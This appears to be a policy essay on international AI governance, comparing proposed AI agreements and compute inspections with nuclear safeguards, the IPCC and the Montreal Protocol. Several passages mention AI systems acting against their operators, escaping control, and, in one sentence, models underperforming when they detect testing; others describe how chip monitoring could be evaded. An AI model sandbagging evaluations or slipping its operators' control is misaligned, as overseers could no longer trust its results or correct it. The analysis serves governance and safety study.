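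Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. If a rival were certain to race whatever anyone did, the argument for racing would be hard to answer, and they decline to say what a country should do in that case. In July 2025 they did not think a race between states was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. They also doubt that a lead would bring domination, since a rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself and could steal the leader's model. They put AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would keep out a determined state.

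Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the supporters' main assumption undermines their own case. If superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The rival could erase the lead by stealing the research, but if its spies failed, it might feel it had to use force. A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. And the few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would threaten the democracy the project is supposed to protect.

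This is a good reply to people who expect total victory, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that a country with a lead can set standards and bargain from strength. That claim may well be true, but it is compatible with an agreement, and perhaps even a reason to seek one while the lead lasts. The plan to use a lead for caution also assumes that the leader will know when to slow down. In 2026, staff at several companies were asking their government for help with slowing down, which suggests that the leaders do not feel free to do so.

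### What an agreement would be for, and how states could leave it

An agreement to limit AI needs a purpose by which its members can judge when to end the limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while people keep using today's safe applications. Finke, whose July 2026 paper assumes similar limits, asks how anyone would know when development could safely resume. The imagined agreement includes the NATO states and China, while some weaker states remain outside it.

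Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. Accuracy, the most important, is whether meeting the condition means that the danger has fallen. Sovereignty comes next, and is how much freedom states keep to change their minds. Verifiability is whether everyone can agree that the condition is met, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have successfully used a similar one.

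| Finke's ratings | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Nobody has managed to write down the condition for lifting the limits that would best track the danger. Experts could vote on whether the risk has fallen, but governments may not want to hand them that decision. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Companies that wanted the limits lifted would put a lot of effort into meeting any condition on paper. Finke would therefore leave the conditions to a new organisation.

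States would also want to be able to leave the agreement before it achieves its purpose. An easy exit makes them more willing to join but less sure of one another. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short, since about 70% of the agreements in a sample of 86 require more. Finke includes the exit mainly because a state that had not signed might acquire enough chips to catch up, and the members would then need time to stay ahead of it. If every state capable of frontier AI joined, Finke would leave the exit out. A small group is more convenient, but its need for an exit makes the agreement less secure.

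Finke assumes that members would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites the one-sentence statement of 2023 as support, although its signatories could not commit a state to anything. So the proposal is for governments already in the right-hand column of the game table. Even among them, a great power's main reason to keep its promise would be its reputation, since Finke assumes that no member can switch off another's chips. The notice period would protect the other members only if a departing state kept to the limits until the period ended, and they would need a way to check that it did.

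## The comparison with nuclear weapons

States that agree to limit AI will have to check on one another, and the best-known inspectors of this kind work for the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, and restrict how companies used a model. They thought that tracking computing power and electricity might make this workable. Companies would follow the rules voluntarily at first, and countries would then write them into law. The agency would exempt smaller models and deal only with existential risk, not with matters such as what an AI may tell its users.

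Guterres took up the idea in July, when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. In his speech, *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the IPCC or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. These three do very different jobs, and only the IAEA sends inspectors to look for cheating, but Guterres didn't say how much power the new body should have.

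Altman has kept returning to the idea. In June 2026, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit*. OpenAI now wants an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July, Altman argued that rival powers had found ways to govern dangerous technologies together before, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. A candidate for UN secretary-general wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

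### What researchers take from nuclear history

Scholars use the comparison more cautiously than politicians do. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address: how people handle a powerful technology in its early years, how rival states behave, what international institutions and agreements can do, and how one country can regulate safety at home.

The work on the early years is mostly about secrecy and failed attempts at control. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, despite its tight security. Hatz reports that Ord concludes from this that a company or government can't plan to leave safety research until just before it builds a very powerful AI, because rivals will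 have learned enough to be close behind.

Studies of rivalry borrow ideas such as deterrence and the arms race, though most scholars think "arms race" is the wrong name for competition over a technology with so many civilian uses. In one model, spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. Studies of institutions discuss the IAEA more than any other nuclear model, but most also stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single institution. Researchers who study domestic regulation are the most optimistic about the comparison. They suggest, for example, that AI developers should have to show that a risk is below an agreed level, as nuclear plant operators do.

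Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies a vocabulary and warnings about what failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, a proposal for international control of AI has a precedent in the American plan of 1946 for atomic energy. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives less support to a politician who wants an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, because that proposal depends on how alike the two technologies are.

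### Bombs and AI models

In the same speech in which he welcomed an agency like the IAEA, Guterres named three ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Powerful models are already widely available, AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead AI development. The table lists other differences.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Essential inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, data and expertise |
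| Making a second one | Needs as much material as the first | Copying a file |
| What outsiders can see | Large plants, test explosions, traces of material | Large data centres, but not what the chips are computing |
| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every kind of office work, and much else |
| Who builds them | Governments | Mostly companies |
| How harm happens | Someone uses a weapon, or there is an accident | Someone misuses a model, or it acts against its operators' wishes |
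| Deterrence | The threat of retaliation | The threat of sabotage, so far only a proposal |

The biggest difference is probably that AI models can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief could fit it on a portable drive or send it over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Unlike someone who steals a nuclear bomb, the thief could then make as many copies as they have chips to run.

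Inspectors can also measure a weapon in ways that have no equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody can yet examine an AI model and show, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, that it will not do something harmful.

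Private ownership of AI matters less than people often suppose. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Private ownership complicates negotiations between states, but a government can inspect a company on its own territory far more easily than foreigners can inspect an army.

Arms control is also based on the assumption that whoever owns a weapon controls it. Unlike a warhead, an AI system might act against its owner's intentions. A promise never to use AI as a weapon would help against misuse by states, but an agreement to prevent loss of control would have to cover how developers build and test their models.

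### Whether deterrence could work for AI

During the Cold War, each superpower could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an AI version of this deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

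The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so rivals must guess how far along it is. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its data centres. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a closer nuclear precedent. Some scholars argue that Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme afterwards.

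The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence will fail in a winner-takes-all race because states will accept even a high chance of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat. But leaders would accept that risk only if they thought defeat was worse than losing control of AI. In the models by Roussel and colleagues, states hold back without any threat of sabotage if they fear loss of control enough.

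### How IAEA inspectors check

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it. Inspectors then compare the plant operators' records with their own measurements. They also look for activities the state has not declared, using satellite images and dust samples that can contain traces of uranium or plutonium.

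The accounting uses a simple formula:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors find 506 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the gap would be worrying, but it could also be a measuring error. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Accounts alone are not enough, so the agency also has more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

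Accounts also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those inspectors were visiting. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in states that accept it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can also call for a special inspection when it thinks it has too little information to do its job.

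Inspectors need a government's permission to enter. Iran cut back its cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, the IAEA was still trying to restart inspections (*Restoring IAEA Inspections in Iran Would Create "Promising Ground" for Wider Progress*, IAEA, 2025). Soon afterwards, UN News (2025) reported that Iran had agreed to resume safeguards.

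### How inspectors could monitor AI computing

Inspectors of AI would mostly count chips instead of uranium. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in large data centres, and few companies can make such chips. A system that combines the main proposals would work like this:

1. Manufacturers give every advanced chip an identity number and enter it in an international register. Sellers check who their customers are, much as banks do. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include both measures in what they call a "pause button" for AI.
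2. States declare their large data centres, and developers give notice of large training runs.
3. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and look for tampering.
4. Between visits, data centres report how they use their chips. Belfield describes a way to check these reports: an inspector sends a mathematical challenge to a random chip, and a chip that is busy with a secret training run may not answer in time. Electricity use and heat provide more clues.
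5. States that break the rules lose access to new chips, and inspectors make sure that any hardware they cannot check stays switched off. This last rule comes from Scher and colleagues.

Much of this can be done with existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as possible today, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To cover the gaps between inspections, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection through which a cluster exchanges data with the outside world, rather than each chip.

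Random checks can be surprisingly efficient. If a share *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering a gap is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a stock are missing, inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of discovering the loss. A small diversion from a large stock is much harder to detect. If 1,000 chips were missing out of 10 million, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for the same chance.

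But 1,000 chips may be too few to be worth finding. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about the rate a leading 2023 chip reached in training. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would take 100,000 of these chips 29 days and 1,000 nearly eight years. In this respect AI inspectors would have an easier job than the IAEA, which has to look for amounts of nuclear material as small as a few kilograms.

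### Where the monitoring could fail

This advantage shrinks as the technology improves. If better algorithms cut the necessary calculations to a ninth, the 1,000 chips would need less than eleven months, and newer chips would need even less. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that progress will make any fixed threshold out of date. They suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly, lowering it when a model matches earlier ones with less computing. That seems sensible, but a lower threshold means more data centres to inspect, and eventually there may be too many.

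Secret data centres are another weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not cover undeclared chips, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite American export controls. Unlike plutonium, chips give off no radiation. A cluster of 100,000 chips would still be hard to hide, because each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and the whole cluster would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A cluster of 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary factory.

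Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing, since the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because training usually needs faster connections than answering questions does. More intrusive checks could reveal more but could also expose trade secrets or military work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study that sets out four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest involves surprise inspections and monitoring that could catch active deception, and the study describes it as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

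Counting chips does very little once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. Monitoring chips could delay more powerful models, but it would not remove dangerous abilities that are already publicly available.

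Hatz cites a study of nuclear verification by Baker, who thinks these problems could shrink to the size of those nuclear inspectors have dealt with, provided governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. A simpler option may be available sooner. The online magazine AI Frontiers has published an argument that the United States and China could give auditors full access to their main AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. But someone would still have to act on any violation the auditors found. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that even the IAEA, whose checks governments consider indispensable, has trouble with enforcement when relations between states are bad.

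### Four criticisms of the comparison

Afina and Lewis think the IAEA has done its job very well, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit it with discovering several other cases of cheating and helping to reverse most of them, though not North Korea's. They object to the comparison with AI because AI lacks measurable traces, is software for mass use, and is hard or impossible to contain once released openly.

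Counting chips answers part of this objection. Afina and Lewis mention the supercomputers that AI training can require but give them little weight because AI has such widespread applications. An agency for frontier AI would need to inspect only the few places where companies build the strongest models, not most applications. The objection does hold for models that anyone can already download. Afina and Lewis suggest instead a body like the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its radio rules at conferences held every three or four years, which is slow for AI.

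In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. In their view, peaceful nuclear technology is clearly separate from military nuclear technology, since a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium. AI has no such separation, because the same model might help design a medicine or a nerve agent.

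The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less sharp than this suggests. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and France extracts plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, from used fuel to make more fuel. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line was. Governments had to negotiate that line, and they could negotiate one for AI too, but it would probably be cruder, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

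Klyman and Piliero think governments can control who has the chips to build leading models. Beyond that, they would limit what states do with AI instead of trying to contain it. They favour rules like the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships themselves, and suggest that states could similarly notify each other of AI accidents or large training runs. They also cite the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Rules of conduct are easier to agree on and remain useful as technology changes, but a promise about how to use AI gives little protection against a system that its owners cannot control.

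Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack, whose essay also appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. They say the comparison also ignores how the understanding of nuclear danger changed after the early Cold War. They think the gradual disruption they liken to nuclear winter has already begun, with AI spreading disinformation and social media algorithms dividing people.

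They have a good point about how damage spreads, but some of the feared disasters could begin abruptly, for instance with the release of a pathogen. Their comparison also gives countries a reason to cooperate that they may not have intended. In a severe nuclear winter, the country that attacked first would starve along with everyone else, even if nobody fired back. Losing control of an AI would likewise endanger the country that built it. If leaders believed this, each would have a reason for restraint that did not depend on the other side's weapons.

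AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of the nuclear model. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition. Chips are AI's closest equivalent, but smugglers can move them, China can learn to make its own, and better algorithms can partly replace them. Export controls delay the spread of advanced AI, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

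This is a strong argument against relying on chip controls for decades, but a weaker one against using them for a few years while governments work out something better. The nuclear cartel also lost control of some of its technology. Pakistan built its centrifuges with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European project, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. But the controls still made bombs slower and more expensive to build.

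The article also argues that the nuclear framework does not fit AI because even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. But this gradual value could make an AI agreement easier to keep. A state that secretly trained a slightly better model would gain only a slight advantage, far less than it would from a hidden bomb, so inspectors could miss small violations without serious consequences. This would no longer be true if some level of AI gave its owner a decisive lead, which the article considers possible but unproven.

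The article recommends standards bodies and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines, instead of an IAEA for AI. These bodies could handle most uses of AI well, but they are less suited to a danger that arises inside the developer's data centre, before there is a product to regulate.

### Whether nuclear history is encouraging

The first attempt at international nuclear control failed, though people who want an IAEA for AI usually treat nuclear control as a success. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his country's plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, wanted the Americans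 to destroy theirs first. The United States tested an atomic bomb in the Pacific less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

Hatz reports several explanations for the plan's failure, including growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy, and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works she reviewed, stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. China could easily see a cap on AI the same way if it froze an American lead. A cap that let China catch up might avoid this, but it would be much harder to get Washington to accept.

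Röhrlich calls it too simple to say, as people usually do, that Hiroshima shocked leaders into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and that AI may therefore need a similar shock. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the spread. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to limit weapons, but also to promote nuclear technology and American leadership. The rules that followed were the ones states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. An AI agency would probably also begin with weak powers and founders who had mixed motives.

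Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from others. By then the world had been through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which a few different decisions might have led to nuclear war. With AI, states might not have to wait until they were equally strong to agree on a treaty. In 1946 Stalin had no reason to fear that American bombs would go off by themselves in the United States and destroy the Soviet Union. An AI system that escaped its makers could endanger every country, including a rival that was years behind.

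The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done a lot of good. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But the treaty did not stop the superpowers from building more warheads. The world's stock nearly doubled after 1968, to about 70,000 in 1986, before falling to around 12,000. We also have only one history to learn from, and the absence of a nuclear war since 1945 may owe as much to luck as to treaties.

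Much of the arms control that governments built has since ended. The treaty that banned the SS-20 ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In *G7 France*, his contribution to a publication for the 2026 summit, IAEA head Grossi warns that people in several countries increasingly think having nuclear weapons might make them safer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* describes "hard-won global understandings" as collapsing and blames great-power competition for undermining cooperation on both AI and nuclear war.

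Nuclear agreements have effects that outlast them. The United States and Russia dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, and rebuilding them would take many years. If an agreement to pause AI training lapsed, the chips would still be in their data centres, and companies could resume training within days.

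## The comparison with climate change and the ozone layer

If companies can resume training within days, an agreement on AI will last only as long as governments keep believing in the danger. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want inspectors and limits, while those who compare it to climate change are mostly thinking of the IPCC and want governments to agree on the facts first. The ozone layer is a more ambitious comparison, because the Montreal Protocol set limits and countries mostly kept to them.

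### How the IPCC gets governments to accept its findings

The IPCC's 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report. They and international organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among the nominees. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 review comments.

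Delegates and authors then spend a week or two going through the short summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. This protects the science fairly well, but politics still affects what the summary includes. In 2014, delegates cut material breaking down emissions by groups of countries from one summary because it bore on who ought to pay, though the full report kept it.

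An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder to reach as climate change has become more political, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. A government's approval also doesn't bind its successors. American delegates had been approving IPCC summaries since 1990, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the organisation.

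### The proposals of autumn 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed something similar for AI in her September 2023 State of the Union speech. The Italian news agency ANSA reports that she wanted a "global panel" of scientists, technology companies and independent experts. On 26 October Sunak also cited the IPCC as an inspiration. He said he would propose an expert panel, nominated by the countries and organisations attending the 2023 summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report.

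A week later, at the summit, von der Leyen (2023) recalled the IPCC idea in *Remarks of President von der Leyen* and then set out a system with four parts: independent scientists, international standards for testing, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a network for raising alerts. Only the scientists resemble the IPCC, but she wanted them to evaluate AI systems themselves, with public money and supercomputers, while the IPCC only assesses research that others have published.

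### What governments built

Sunak got most of what he asked for. According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed at the summit to develop an independent international report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates come out between the full reports, such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covers safeguards and risk management.

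More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the advisers gave only technical feedback and the writers had the final say. The contributors disagree about a great deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Hinton, who has warned of extinction, as a senior adviser alongside Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was in the writing group. China nominated an adviser. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, declined to back the 2026 edition.

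The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual report and may also issue briefs on particular topics. It may not deal with military AI, which is a large omission for anyone comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

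The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member was too close to a state-owned bank.

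| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | The 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and remedies | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers | A chair and a team of more than 30 | 40 appointed experts |
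| What governments do | Nominate authors, review drafts, approve summaries | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
| Output so far | Six full assessments, plus special reports | An interim report, two full reports, shorter updates | A preliminary report (July 2026), a first brief (September 2026) |

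The biggest difference from the IPCC is that governments do not approve any part of either AI report. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the UN panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies out, but four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American ones.

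Leaving governments out has made the AI bodies much faster. The UN panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a report in July. The IPCC stopped taking in new research six months before it published its 2021 volume. That gap was fine for the climate, but at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would more than triple in six months. The drawback of leaving governments out is that one that dislikes the findings can say it never agreed to them. Given what Trump did to the IPCC, though, line-by-line approval might not have kept the US involved anyway.

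Working faster also makes assessments somewhat less rigorous. Oweke points out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that governments left its working methods vague because they couldn't agree on them. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on rules for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish those rules.

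### Why AI risk is harder to assess than the climate

Climate scientists can measure warming in degrees and its main cause in parts per million of carbon dioxide, which an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has recorded since 1958. They can convert methane into a roughly equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of each gas has about the same effect on the climate regardless of where it is emitted. These shared units are why a treaty can contain a figure such as 2°C.

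AI researchers have many measurements, but most are of ability rather than danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Once every leading model passes a test, researchers can't use it to compare them, so they have to keep writing new tests and restarting the record, as if climate scientists had to throw out their thermometers every two years. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete is probably the closest to a common scale, but a model that can do a week of programming may be safe or dangerous depending on its goals and what it can access.

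An AI model may also underperform on a test if it detects that it is being tested, whereas measuring a glacier does not change how fast it melts.

AI companies have more control over the evidence about their products' risks than Exxon had over the evidence for global warming. Exxon's own scientists forecast warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on it in public. But Exxon could not stop anyone else from measuring the air, whereas AI companies own the systems that need testing. They produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel, and they largely design the safety tests too. Some laws now require disclosures, but government experts mostly see whatever test data the developers choose to share. The panel thinks AI needs independent testing, as medicines and aircraft do.

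The AI reports are also hard to compare from one year to the next. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. By contrast, the IPCC has repeatedly estimated how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1990 and 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

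That history should also encourage people who want an IPCC for AI. The range of estimates hardly narrowed in the first two decades, and in 1990 the IPCC expected to need at least another ten years to detect the human effect on the climate beyond doubt. Governments still signed the climate convention two years later, so an assessment can be useful long before the science is settled. But climate scientists in 1990 had a physical theory, and the top of their range was only three times the bottom. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median estimate of the risk among people worried about AI was more than 160 times the median among sceptics.

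The IPCC also writes the methods countries use to count their emissions, so that a tonne in Brazil's accounts means the same as a tonne in Poland's. AI may need an equivalent of this more than of the IPCC's better-known work. In November 2026 Guterres called for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" from AI, Xinhua reports. The UN panel can't supply these on its own, since its mandate is to synthesise existing research. AI safety institutes, which test models, would have to do much of the work of developing them.

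### Whether defining the risk has become a contest between states

Some people doubt that governments will ever agree on the facts, however good the science gets. The Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025), a commentary by an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that shared fears about AI have produced little cooperation because states compete to define the risk. It says the United States talks about existential risk from frontier models, which makes American companies indispensable to any solution. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its role as a regulator, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The commentary concludes that a single agreed account of AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and that different systems of governance should compete in practice.

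There is some truth in this. When the UN panel's members took office, China's delegate wanted them to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue". After the panel presented its report to everyone at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the American official spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes both). Even definitions can be political. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and expects policies based on that definition to have the same omission.

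Later events don't fit the account of American motives well, though. By February 2026 the American delegate at the UN was warning against attempts to "regulate or stifle" AI, and Kratsios took a similar position at the Security Council in September. The companies' interests had hardly changed. If a new president can reverse a country's view of the danger, that view doesn't follow simply from the national interest.

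People can disagree about which risks to emphasize and still establish facts. The UN panel, whose members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, broadly agreed on a report that warns of possible catastrophe and a lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Climate diplomats fought just as hard over whether to count emissions by country, by person or since 1850, but their dispute did not undermine the temperature record. AI risk has no comparable measurement, and until it does, governments will find it much easier to pick the risk that suits them.

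### Donelan's comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, chose a more ambitious precedent when she opened the 2023 summit. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, she says that governments managed to "ratify the Montreal Protocol" within two years of the ozone hole's discovery, and then changed how private companies behaved.

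She had the dates slightly wrong. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer on 16 May 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years and four months later, on 16 September 1987. That day, 24 countries and the European Community signed it. Enough countries had ratified the treaty, formally binding themselves to it, for it to take effect on 1 January 1989, and the last UN members ratified it in 2009. Her version also leaves out the thirteen years between chemists' first warning and the protocol. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting gases in 1978, nine years before the treaty was adopted.

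In another respect, her example is stronger than she made it sound. When governments signed the treaty, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. Aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine from the gases came out about two weeks later. The negotiators acted on a theory, some laboratory chemistry and a frightening observation that they couldn't fully explain. That is closer to the position with AI than the usual story, in which proof came before action.

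The protocol succeeded partly because only a few dozen chemical companies made the gases, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. The UN panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. At several steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the market: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and Nvidia for designing them. But anyone can download an AI model once its developer has published the weights, whereas refrigerator makers needed a physical supply of the gases.

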